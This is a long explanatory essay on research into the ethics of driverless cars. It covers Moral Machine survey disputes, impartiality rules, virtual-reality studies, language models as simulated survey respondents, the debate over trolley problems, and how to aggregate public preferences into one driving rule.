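In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car decided only from features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, while the other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the car that ignored personal features.

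Bigman and Gray also ask readers to imagine a Moral Machine that made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians. The combined answers might well show a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars that discriminate by race. Bigman and Gray think the same reasoning applies to gender, age and status.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues accept that participants could not explicitly ask for equal treatment, but argue that people who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it when they answered. They argue that the effect of age would have disappeared if millions had done so, but this is true only if nearly everybody had. An effect of 0.49 is arithmetically possible even if age played no part in 51% of the answers, as long as all the others favoured the young.

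Awad and colleagues' objection to the wording is better. In Bigman and Gray's main study, the first two options contain the word "kill" and the third, equal treatment, does not, so it sounds kinder than it is. One could describe the same policy as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which few would find attractive. Bigman and Gray had partly foreseen this problem. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues point out that support for equal treatment then fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

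Some of that drop may be due to the change in participants rather than the change in wording, because the second study used a convenience sample from Mechanical Turk and included no British participants. Even with the harsher wording, 92.6% of participants wanted cars to ignore gender, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% status. Opinion was much more evenly split on lawfulness, with 53.1% preferring to spare people who obeyed the law.

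The reply also contains previously unpublished data from Awad and colleagues. After the 13 dilemmas, some visitors saw a page with nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and leaving it in the middle meant treating them alike. Among 585,531 users, the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for law-abiding pedestrians remained strong. For gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving against staying on course, the most common answer was equal treatment. Social status was the one clear contradiction, because visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the slider.

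The slider results are not conclusive. The sliders started from an estimate based on the visitor's own forced choices, which may have anchored people to those choices, and no text explained what the middle meant. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, but only about a third moved the least-used slider. Awad and colleagues looked separately at the sliders that people moved and found the same pattern. But these people were still visitors to the same website, and they had just answered 13 questions about who should die.

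Both teams found that people want cars to save more lives, and that most people, when given the option, want gender, fitness and status to make no difference. The teams' results differ mainly on age and, to a lesser extent, jaywalking. A regulator could reasonably rely on the agreement about gender and status. Answers about age depend so much on how the question is asked that no single percentage should be given much weight.

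A real car has more than three options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) describes one experiment in which participants chose between a dilemma's two original responses, and another in which they could also choose a compromise or an alternative that reframed the problem. A survey about cars could similarly add an option to brake hard and swerve part of the way.

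### What would equal treatment be?

A programmer who reads that 97.9% of people want men and women treated equally still doesn't know what a car should do when it is about to kill a woman and can save her only by swerving and killing a man. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that most people are really asking for impartiality. They take the term from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who calls a choice impartial if a certain kind of consideration doesn't influence it. Here, the personal characteristics of the possible victims must not influence who dies.

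Impartiality in this sense only rules things out, so the car also needs a rule for choosing what to do. Paulo and colleagues consider several that ignore personal characteristics. The car could stay on course and kill the woman, choose at random, or stay on course in one accident and swerve in the next. All of these are impartial, but they don't all give the man and the woman the same chance of survival. Random choice does, whereas staying on course gives the woman none, simply because she was in the way.

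A rule that works in one case can be absurd in another. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car about to hit a mother and her child. It can swerve left, which kills only the child, or right, which kills only the mother. Staying on course would kill both, so a program that chose at random among all three actions might kill both. A sensible program would first discard that option and then choose at random between the other two.

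They tested three of these impartial rules on 102 participants, who each answered nine questions. Each question posed a dilemma between a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, or a child and an elderly person, and offered one of the rules as a third option. Participants chose the rule 76% of the time when it was to stay on course, 67% when it was to choose at random and 61% when it was to alternate.

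The type of victim made a bigger difference. Participants chose the impartial option in 90% of the gender dilemmas and 74% of the status dilemmas, but in only 41% of the age dilemmas. In the other 59% they chose to save the child. In Bigman and Gray's studies, 77% and then 61% had wanted equal treatment of young and old. Paulo and colleagues suggest that wording may explain the difference, because their participants had to endorse a specific rule instead of the word "equally". The percentages are rough, with only 102 participants, but it seems plausible that support for ignoring age shrinks as a survey spells out what that involves.

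Staying on course was the most popular rule, but it has a drawback that these three dilemmas could not reveal because none of them included a passenger. In the first section's example, a car's brakes fail as it approaches five pedestrians, and it can avoid them only by hitting a barrier. A car that always stays on course would be impartial about age, gender and status, but in this situation it would always kill the pedestrians and never its passenger.

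### What people say and what they do

The Moral Machine and its critics rely on what people say about imaginary accidents. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (2019) distinguishes studies of moral judgments, which record what people claim is right, from studies of moral actions, which record what people do in a given situation. Bonnefon and colleagues found that participants approved of a car they would rather not buy, so people's approval may be a poor guide to what they buy.

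In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn and colleagues asked participants to choose between giving one mouse an electric shock and letting five other mice receive it. Participants believed the shock was real, but it was fake. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did, but partly predicted how they thought and felt about the decision. Bostyn, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, considers hypothetical dilemmas crucial to the field, but thinks that research based only on them may miss important causes of real behaviour.

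The mouse experiment is less damaging to surveys about cars than it might seem. The experimenters did not ask participants whether shocking the one mouse was right, so the result does not show that people acted against their own judgment of that case. Moreover, a moral default is a rule that someone sets in advance for other people's cars, so what people think a car ought to do matters more than what they would do themselves in the moment.

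Researchers can't stage real crashes as experiments, so they use virtual reality to get closer to real behaviour. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) found in *Virtual Morality* that people were far more willing to sacrifice the man in virtual reality than in a written version. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025) reviewed 29 papers in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* and give the figures for the first of that paper's two studies as 70% in virtual reality and 20% in the written version.

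Answers to driving dilemmas seem to depend less on the format. In *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019), Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues presented dilemmas to 178 people in two studies, as text or as a realistic road scene. In the first study, participants used either a headset or an ordinary screen. In the second, everyone wore a headset, and the time limit was sometimes as short as 1.2 seconds. Across the conditions, participants saved children about 90% of the time, women about 60% and elderly people about 10%. The method changed these choices only slightly, although in the second study people valued the elderly more highly in the realistic scenes than in the text.

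The Moral Machine's cartoon pictures therefore probably did not create the preference for the young. But although a headset made the choice more vivid, Sütfeld and colleagues' participants were also forced to hit one obstacle or the other.

Making an experiment more realistic does not always make it a better guide to what people want. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a simulator experiment in which 32 drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility. When the choice was between hitting five pedestrians and hitting one, 43% spared the five. When the other path was clear, only 62.5% avoided the five. The rest can't have wanted to hit five people when they could have hit nobody. They ran out of time, so a driverless car that copied them would copy a human limitation.

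### Judging ordinary driving

Most of this research concerns emergencies, but most of the risk that a car distributes among people comes from ordinary driving. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) studied everyday situations. In one of their stories, a parent driving a child to school reaches a yellow light. The researchers independently varied the parent's character (caring or abusive), whether the parent obeyed the rule (stopping or speeding up to beat the red), and the outcome (getting the child to school on time or having a minor collision).

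In the first study, 457 professional ethicists rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was, from 1 to 10. About half read the stories, and the rest watched them as computer-generated videos. The table shows how much higher the ethicists rated the good version of each feature than the bad one.

| | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| **Good character** | 1.06 | 3.72 |
| **Obeyed the rule** | −1.37 | 1.66 |
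| **No collision** | 1.97 | 0.13 |

Readers rated drivers who broke the rule more highly than drivers who obeyed it, while viewers rated the drivers who obeyed it more highly. If Cecchini and colleagues had only analyzed the two groups together, they would have found a gap of 0.14 points and concluded that obeying traffic rules makes almost no difference. The collision also mattered a good deal to readers but hardly at all to viewers.

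Cecchini and colleagues have no compelling explanation for the readers' preference for rule-breakers, which did not appear in an earlier study with the same written stories. They suggest that readers may have seen the violations as minor or justified. In their second study, 146 students watched the scenes on a 360-degree screen. Good character, obeying the rule and avoiding a collision all raised the students' ratings, and character again mattered most.

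Character may have seemed important partly because of how the stories present it. The bad drivers include an abusive parent and a man who is violent to animals, and their behavior would make it hard for participants to concentrate on a traffic light. All the drivers were also human. A driverless car has no character in that sense, though Cecchini and colleagues think people may read something like aggression or courtesy into how it accelerates and brakes.

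Choices about whom to hit were much the same on paper and in a headset, but judgments about a yellow light reversed between a page and a screen. A regulator who set defaults for ordinary traffic by surveying the public in only one format could end up with a rule that the same public would reject in another.

### Language models as respondents

Large surveys are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried using language models to predict or simulate people's answers. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers, including the Moral Machine's. The models had to predict what share of a group had chosen each option.

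A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction no better than assuming that people split evenly scores 0. If 75% of people chose option A and 25% chose option B, an even split is off by 25 percentage points. A model that predicts 60% and 40% is off by 15, so it removes 10 of the 25 points of error and scores 40. The benchmark itself divides by an average over each dataset, which keeps the score stable when people are evenly split. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80.

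That model dates from early 2025, and current ones are far more capable. Larger models scored higher, and scores correlated with performance on a demanding test of general knowledge, so newer models would probably do better. Two other findings are more worrying for this use. The models predicted ordinary opinion surveys better than moral dilemmas. And the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant improved its predictions where people mostly agree but made them worse where people are most divided, which is where a survey about moral defaults is most useful.

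The models also did worse when Hu and colleagues asked about particular groups instead of the general population. The loss was smallest for groups defined by gender (1.24 points) and largest for those defined by how religious they are (9.91 points). Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, found something similar using two models and US answers to the World Values Survey. Giving a model a demographic profile to imitate did not clearly improve its results overall, and the worst distortions affected a small set of questions and underrepresented groups.

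Language models may also be biased towards niceness. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports this bias in models that took on the age, gender and student status of typical survey participants and judged people's motives in workplace stories.

Closer agreement with human data would still leave some problems, because the data themselves are flawed. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores models by how far their nine average effects are from those of the Moral Machine's visitors. A model with a perfect score would reproduce the forced choices of a self-selected crowd, including a preference for people of high status that the same crowd rejected when it could answer with a slider.

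Researchers could still use simulated respondents to test a questionnaire before real people see it, for example to find wording that changes the answers. Hu and colleagues warn against replacing human participants with simulated ones, because this could deny marginalised people the chance to shape decisions that affect them. Even if a model predicted a cyclist's answers perfectly, the cyclist would have had no say in how closely cars may pass.

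## How researchers' experiments shape the public debate

A survey that reaches millions of people also changes what they talk about. Edmond Awad, who helped build the Moral Machine as a student at MIT, says in the interview *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust* that the website was meant from the start both to collect data on many kinds of accident and to make people aware that machines were beginning to make moral decisions. By the time of the interview, about six years after the launch, more than eight million people had played. For many of them, a question about whom a car should kill was probably their introduction to the ethics of driverless cars.

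### How an experiment sets the agenda

Communication researchers use the term *agenda-setting* for influence over which questions people think about, rather than over their opinions on those questions. Visitors to the Moral Machine choose what a car should do once somebody is certain to die, and they have no way to say that the car was going too fast. Awad and colleagues left out the option of driving more slowly and stopping safely because they wanted visitors to face a difficult choice with no fully satisfying answer. They accept that safe driving and appropriate speed are critically important to the wider debate.

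The site also determines which facts about people visitors can weigh. Age, gender and fitness vary between dilemmas, so visitors think about those traits. They don't learn whether the person on the crossing benefits from driverless cars. An equally popular site could have shown a street outside a school and asked how fast a driverless car should pass it, listing the journey time and yearly number of injured children for each speed. Journalists would then probably have spent the following years asking engineers about speed.

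Awad also says in the interview that, to attract more people, the team made some design decisions that were "not ideal for a scientific experiment," such as asking participants little about themselves and keeping text to a minimum. The press then simplified the project further. Some headlines suggested that MIT was collecting votes to program real cars, which the team never planned to do. Muoio (2017), in *This MIT professor says there is still one huge challenge*, introduced readers to driverless cars through the runaway trolley problem and the 3 million people who had already considered it.

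A format like this also favours problems that can be shown in a picture. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, compare cars with the risk scores that some US courts use to help decide who waits for trial in jail. If two groups of defendants reoffend at different rates, a score cannot both mean the same thing for each group and produce the same error rates for each, so courts have to give up one kind of fairness to get the other. This choice is hard to turn into a trolley-like dilemma, yet Bonnefon and colleagues suspect that trade-offs of this kind most need psychological study.

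Bonnefon and colleagues also report that when people gave public talks about driverless cars, someone in the audience would ask about trolley problems, whatever the speaker's topic. They write that the method threatened to dominate the conversation at the expense of more central questions, such as overall safety and environmental efficiency. This evidence is anecdotal, but they had little reason to exaggerate it.

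### Four roles for a scientist

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes four roles that scientists can take in politics:

- A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in what decision-makers do with them.
- A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers but does not tell them what to choose.
- An issue advocate argues for a particular choice and so tries to narrow the options.
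- An honest broker sets out the whole range of options, so that decision-makers can choose by their own values.

Researchers can play different roles in a debate over how much room a driverless car should leave when it passes a cyclist. A researcher who tells a city how many injuries to expect from a one-metre gap is an arbiter, and one who campaigns for a gap of a metre and a half is an advocate. A broker would add to the city's options, which could include slower cars, separate cycle lanes and keeping driverless cars out of the city.

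The Moral Machine team plays more than one role. Its finding that countries fall into three clusters would interest a psychologist who doesn't study cars, so that part is close to pure science. The team acts much like an arbiter when it tells policymakers what citizens prefer and leaves them free to depart from those preferences. Unlike an arbiter, though, it chose its own question instead of waiting to be asked, and then persuaded others that the question mattered.

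The team mostly avoids advocating whom a car should save, but it does advocate polling the public about such choices, and it favors driverless cars. Awad and colleagues say a major reason for crowdsourcing is to improve trust in driverless cars and their social acceptance. Bonnefon and colleagues want to know which principles people expect machines to follow "lest they opt out" of beneficial technology.

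Hess (2020), in *Incumbent-led transitions and civil society*, studied US consumer organisations that were campaigning for a slower introduction of advanced driverless cars and a faster introduction of existing driver-assistance technology. A broker would have to present this option, which a website cannot do if every car on it is already driverless.

### Experiments on a technology that does not exist yet

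In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) call this kind of work "science fiction science" and offer a general defence of it. Researchers run controlled experiments on how people would think and behave if they had a technology that nobody has yet. Participants might read a description, look at pictures as in the Moral Machine, put on a virtual-reality headset or take orders from a robot boss.

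The case for simulating a technology before it exists rests on the *Collingridge dilemma*, which David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easiest to steer when it is new, but people know least then about what it will do. By the time they know, habits and institutions have formed around it. Rahwan and colleagues give the example of social media. If psychologists had simulated it in the laboratory before it existed, they might have noticed that it made people compare themselves with others or express moral outrage, and regulators would not have spent years catching up.

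Rahwan and colleagues warn that participants today may not behave as real users will, that the real technology may differ from the one in the experiment, and that society may change in the meantime. About twenty years ago, for example, researchers asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to enhance their minds, but nanotechnology did not develop in that direction. Rahwan and colleagues therefore recommend studying technologies that exist at least as a small prototype, and effects that are moderate and appear soon.

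Driverless cars meet these conditions fairly well, since prototypes were driving in a US government competition in 2007. However, the 2015 surveys included questions about buying a driverless car. Rahwan and colleagues note that fully driverless cars are still not for sale, and most people who use one today hail it as a taxi.

### Did the experiments influence policy?

Rahwan and colleagues make strong claims for the influence of their own example, behavioural studies of driverless cars. They write that these studies allowed policy debates to take place ahead of the technology and informed specific recommendations and later laws. They also write that the Moral Machine contributed to a significant debate in civil society, which in turn informs policymaking. The evidence for these claims varies a good deal.

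The debate ran ahead of the technology, but the experiments did not start it. Rahwan and colleagues themselves point out that ethicists and transportation experts were discussing such accidents before the mid-2010s. The German jurist Josef Kohler had raised a similar question in 1915, asking whether the law should punish a driver who can no longer stop and steers into one person instead of another. The Moral Machine's visitor numbers are good evidence that it brought the debate an audience of millions.

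Rahwan and colleagues cite Hess on the debate in civil society. Hess's abstract lists four parts of the consumer groups' strategy: an alternative political goal, several targets in government and industry, a broad coalition, and tactics such as lobbying, media work and opinion polls. The goal concerns how quickly self-driving cars should be introduced, and none of the four parts concerns whom a car should spare. This is good evidence that civil society was active, but not that the Moral Machine contributed to that activity.

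The link to recommendations is better documented, though the evidence is awkward. Rahwan and colleagues cite two sets of recommendations, and Bonnefon is first author on one of them, a 2020 document on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. The research therefore had an obvious route into the document. But when researchers draw on their own work as advisers, that does not show that policymakers would have found it useful independently. If Bonnefon was included among the experts because of the experiments, as seems likely, that is still some evidence of their influence.

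For laws, the source is Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*. They place the 2021 act firmly in the tradition of a German ethics commission. According to Luetge (2017), in *The German ethics code for automated and connected driving*, the transport minister appointed that commission in July 2016 and it presented its code in June 2017. At that point the Moral Machine was still collecting the answers that its creators published in 2018, so those results can't have shaped the code. (Christoph Lütge, whose name also appears as Luetge, sat on the commission, wrote the 2017 paper and co-wrote the 2022 one, so both papers may give the commission generous credit.)

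Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, writes that the trolley problem influenced the commission's report, which helped lead to the act. However, German criminal lawyers had discussed runaway trains long before the Moral Machine website existed. The act also forbids cars to take personal characteristics into account, whereas the website's visitors strongly favoured the young.

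Kriebitz and colleagues write that the Moral Machine raised questions such as whether a car may hit a jaywalker rather than someone who is obeying the law, and so started a debate about what counts as discrimination. Germany's autonomous driving act does not answer that question. If the experiment influenced German law, it probably did so by drawing attention to the subject rather than by supplying the answer.

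Rahwan and colleagues concede that this kind of influence is hard to assess because companies, and sometimes policymakers, do not disclose how they use behavioural research. That is a fair excuse for thin evidence, but also a reason to state their claims more cautiously than they do.

### Are trolley cases too simple?

Even if the experiments mostly influenced the agenda, that influence was good only if trolley cases deserve the attention. Critics often complain that these cases are nothing like real accidents, in which a car has many possible actions, all with uncertain outcomes. Awad and colleagues reply that the simplicity is deliberate, because a realistic crash involves so many factors that an answer to it would apply to little else. Bonnefon and colleagues add that people should take the dilemma seriously without taking it literally. They compare it with bull bars, the metal grilles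 on the front of some vehicles, which many regulators banned because they did disproportionate harm to pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Software could shift harm in the same way, but people couldn't see this by looking at the car.

The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids take the complaint deeper, arguing that reasoning about risk is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, answers with the standard theory of decisions under risk, in which a car weights the value of each action's possible outcomes by their probability and picks the action with the highest total.

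Suppose there is a 10% chance that a pedestrian will step into the road. If the car keeps its speed, the outcome has a value of −100 if the pedestrian steps out and 0 otherwise. Braking hard is certain to give a passenger a minor injury, with a value of −5. Keeping speed has an expected value of 0.1 × −100 = −10, so the car should brake. If the chance were only 3%, the expected value would be −3, and keeping speed would be the better choice. In Keeling's view, trolley cases are useful because they help people work out the values (−100 and −5), not the probabilities, and nobody can calculate an expected value without first setting those values.

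This answer is good but leaves much open, as an example from Awad and colleagues shows. In it, conventional cars kill 100 people, and either of two driverless programs would reduce that number to 20.

| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conventional cars** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Program A** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Program B** | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Program A cuts cyclists' deaths by 75% and Program B by only 5%. Someone who has concluded from trolley cases that every life counts the same has no reason to prefer either program, but many people would object to B because cyclists get almost none of the benefit. Keeling's framework can include that objection because it allows the value of an outcome to depend on fairness. But people considering a dilemma about a single crash have no occasion to raise it.

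Keeling also concedes that trolley cases fail when used directly as instructions for cars, as some philosophers have used them. Derek Leben, for instance, proposed that a car compare everyone's chances of survival under each action and choose the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance. But a real car may not know how many people are involved, let alone their chances, and engineers increasingly train neural networks instead of writing explicit rules. Keeling thinks the cases should help designers work out what matters morally, and that designers then have to find their own way to build it in.

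### Will it ever happen?

Engineers tend to object that such situations do not arise. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed* (2016) quotes an engineer named Chatham, whose team had never had to "pick between the baby stroller or the grandmother". Chatham added that a car facing that choice would usually have made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier, and that the engineers' job is to prevent that mistake. Ten years later, Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* reported that David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, called the trolley problem a myth. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) calls the combination of circumstances needed for such a dilemma "vanishingly unlikely" and contrasts it with the roughly 40,200 Americans who died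 on the roads in 2016.

Awad agrees that a car will not face these dilemmas. But a careful car can still end up in an emergency that someone else caused. In one of Keeling's examples, a bus swerves into a driverless car's lane on a two-lane bridge, and the car must brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Himmelreich doubts that the car has a real choice even then. If it is moving slowly enough to choose, it can usually avoid the crash, and if it is moving too fast to avoid the crash, it has probably lost the control it would need.

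Keeling's main reply, which doesn't depend on who is right about that, is that trolley cases could isolate a morally important feature that also occurs in messier situations. Keeling compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes particles that take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, but the law still predicts fairly well how real gases behave.

Keeling applies this to a claim by Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm, and that trolley dilemmas are very unlikely to help. If a motorcyclist were skidding towards a crowd on the pavement, a driverless car could brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the rest. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Most people would presumably not require that, so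 it seems to matter whether a car does harm or merely allows it.

The example counts against the view that only harm matters. But De Freitas and colleagues, at least in the passage Keeling quotes, call avoiding harm the *main* goal, which allows for other goals. Keeling also agrees with them that trolley cases won't make cars better at avoiding crashes, so they disagree less than it seems. Keeling is defending a philosopher's method for testing principles, and someone could accept that whole defense and still doubt that polling millions of people on such cases is worthwhile.

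Awad and colleagues make the more practical argument that a single crash of this type could do enormous damage to public trust. Bonnefon and colleagues note that the first death in a car in self-driving mode, in 2016, drew more media attention than some 15,000 ordinary US car accidents on the same day. This is a stronger reason for a company to have an answer ready than for public discussion to centre on the rarest kind of crash.

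### Too early, or a distraction?

Awad and colleagues accept that in 2020 it may have been too early to regulate these dilemmas, but think it was the right time to collect preferences, since that could take years. Driverless cars are now on the road, so regulators can no longer say it is too early. But most of the published Moral Machine answers date from 2016 and 2017, when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car or crossed the street in front of one. Awad told the Austrian Academy of Sciences that it would be valuable to study how perceptions change over time. Until someone does, regulators should treat the old answers as a record of what people thought before they had any experience with driverless cars.

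The charge that the trolley problem distracts people is harder to answer. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that the problem detracts from understanding how driverless cars work and from the real ethical issues they raise. The philosopher Hubert Etienne's critique, in the University of Oxford's *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, opens with some of those issues: responsibility, privacy and the kind of society the cars imply. Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) objects that people should plan for a world in which no car kills anyone rather than for what to do when one does.

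Awad and colleagues call it "absolutely true" that carmakers should concentrate on safety, and conclude that social scientists should handle the dilemmas for them. Bonnefon and colleagues, who say they have no inside knowledge of companies' budgets, assume that ethics takes up a tiny fraction of what companies spend on engineering. Both replies are convincing about engineers' time and companies' money, but neither covers the public's attention, which is also limited. A town meeting that discusses for an hour whether cars should spare babies or grandmothers has less time to discuss how fast the cars will pass the school.

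Others think the dilemmas need no special attention because society already has an answer. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports a researcher's view that the existing social contract around driving should apply to automated vehicles, which would essentially solve the trolley problem. This may well be right about many emergencies, but it helps less with Programs A and B, since all 20 people might die in crashes where everyone obeyed the rules.

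### Do the dilemmas frighten people?

Experiments with trolley cases could lead to deaths if they scared people away from safer cars. This worry is reasonable, because people tend to overestimate vivid, easily imagined risks. To test it, Bonnefon and colleagues recruited 400 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, 369 of whom completed the survey. They randomly assigned participants to read three driverless-car dilemmas either before or after answering four questions about such cars. The main analysis covered the 264 people who had never heard of the dilemmas, 132 in each group.

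The table gives the 95% confidence interval for each group's average on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers are more favourable to the cars. The Bayes factor shows how many times better the data fit "no effect" than "some effect".

| | Read dilemmas first | Answered questions first | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Excited about the cars** | 3.4–4.2 | 3.9–4.5 | 2.2 |
| **Would buy one** | 2.7–3.3 | 2.8–3.4 | 6.7 |
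| **Expects them to be safe** | 3.6–4.3 | 3.4–4.1 | 7.4 |
| **Not afraid** | 3.3–3.9 | 3.5–4.1 | 5.8 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Bonnefon and colleagues also looked at how much participants had heard about the dilemmas before the survey. People who had heard more were more enthusiastic about self-driving cars, but they also liked technology more in general. After adjusting for that and for demographics, the researchers found that having heard about the dilemmas had essentially no effect on enthusiasm for the cars.

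The results on safety and buying are reassuring, but the result on excitement is less so. People who had just read the dilemmas scored about 0.4 points lower on excitement, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests the true difference could be anything from a drop of 0.9 to a rise of 0.1. With 132 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. Participants also reported their attitudes minutes after reading three short texts, which is not much like seeing years of headlines or hearing news of a real crash.

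Awad expects that engaging people in the discussion will increase trust, but the same data show no detectable increase after people read the dilemmas. Taking part in a decision might do more than reading about one, but we can't tell from this experiment.

### Asking without prejudging the answer

Researchers cannot ask about everything, but they can let other people help choose the questions. Before writing the options for a survey, a team could interview cyclists, wheelchair users, parents and taxi passengers about what worries them. If most of the cyclists bring up passing distance and none mentions a victim's age, the survey should vary passing distance.

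The team could then test its own framing by randomly assigning participants to a crash dilemma, a choice between Programs A and B, or a question about speed. Suppose 70% of those given the dilemma treat passengers and cyclists equally, but most of those choosing between programs prefer the one that gives cyclists a larger share of the safety gains. The researchers would know that neither answer on its own is "what the public wants", and could publish both. Rahwan and colleagues recommend similar care with numbers, because policymakers may fixate on very uncertain estimates.

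When most people will see only the headline, a study's publicity matters as much as its design. Researchers announcing a survey could state which options they left out and why. If any of them advise a government, they could disclose that role whenever they cite the resulting recommendations as evidence of impact.

Researchers can sometimes use real policies instead of invented dilemmas. Bonnefon and colleagues give the example of two US programs that matched kidney patients with living donors. Before updates in 2016, one gave a patient 3 points for being at the same medical centre as the donor and 2 for being 17 or younger. The other gave 25 points for the same centre and 100 for being 17 or younger. People without medical training can understand these numbers and object to them. For driverless cars, the nearest equivalent would be a table showing how each driving program divides deaths and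 injuries among all groups of road users.

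## Combining many people's preferences into one rule

People give different answers however well researchers ask the question, but a car can follow only one rule at a time. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision. Two aggregation rules can produce opposite decisions from the same answers, so whoever picks the aggregation rule has some influence over whose preferences the car follows.

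### Three choices before anyone votes

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anyone who wants a machine to follow society's views must first decide whose views count (*standing*), how to find out what those views are (*measurement*), and how to combine them (*aggregation*). Different choices give different results, so society has no single view that an engineer could look up.

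Baum illustrates standing with speed. A faster car is good for the people in it, while a slower one uses less energy and pollutes less, which is good for almost everyone else. Baum cites Mersky and Samaras (2016), who found that the energy efficiency of driverless cars varied by 13% depending on how they were programmed. If a car learns to drive from its occupants' choices, nobody else has standing, and the car may well drive fast. It is harder to decide whether children should have standing. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15 and can't vote in ordinary elections, but children cross streets too. Future generations will live with the pollution and can't answer a survey, so someone would have to answer on their behalf.

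Baum illustrates measurement with an environmentalist who drives fast. A car will travel quickly if it learns from this person's driving, but save energy if it learns from their answers to a questionnaire. Both methods are easy to build, and a designer could claim that either one finds the person's true view.

Combining preferences can go wrong even with three people and three options, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose three people rank three driving programs in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever program wins, a majority would prefer a different one. Counting how strongly people feel could settle the choice, but someone would then have to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. Some people also refuse to trade off certain values at all.

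Designers can't leave these choices to the machine, because the choices determine how the machine would work out the answer. Baum compares this to women's suffrage in the United States, where men voted on whether women could vote. A designer who follows public opinion may impose fewer personal views on everyone else but, according to Baum, can't avoid imposing some.

Combining people's views is also different from combining values. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum (not the Seth Baum of the three choices) and Slavkovik call the first social aggregation and the second moral aggregation. Keeling's car does moral aggregation when it weighs a pedestrian's death at −100 against a passenger's minor injury at −5. Setting those two numbers by asking the public would require social aggregation.

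### One set of weights from 1.3 million people

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues built a complete four-step system of this kind for driverless cars.

The first step is to collect data. The researchers used 18,254,285 choices that 1,303,778 visitors had made on the Moral Machine website, about 14 per visitor. They described each possible outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty count the characters of each type, such as women, male athletes or dogs. The other three record the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

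The second step is to learn a *weight vector* for each visitor, a list with one weight for each of the 23 features. An outcome's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the model adds random noise to each score before comparing them. If one outcome scores 0.2 higher than another, the predicted chance that the visitor chooses it is about 58%, and if it scores 2 higher, about 98%. The software searches for the weights that make the visitor's actual answers most likely.

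In the third step, the system averages all 1.3 million vectors, feature by feature. It does this in advance because a car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million models.

In the fourth step, the car scores each available option with the average vector and chooses the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this only for when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle what to do.

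Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the result of the fourth step doesn't depend on the voting rule, although Condorcet's example suggests that it should. Once the average vector represents the population, the option with the highest score wins, or at least ties, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions. The proof works because the noise is the same for every option, so a ranking that puts the higher-scoring of two options first is always at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped.

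This result applies only to the average vector. The majority preferences of the actual visitors can still form a cycle, as they do with Condorcet's three voters. The system avoids such cycles by replacing all the visitors with a single average voter whose choices are slightly uncertain.

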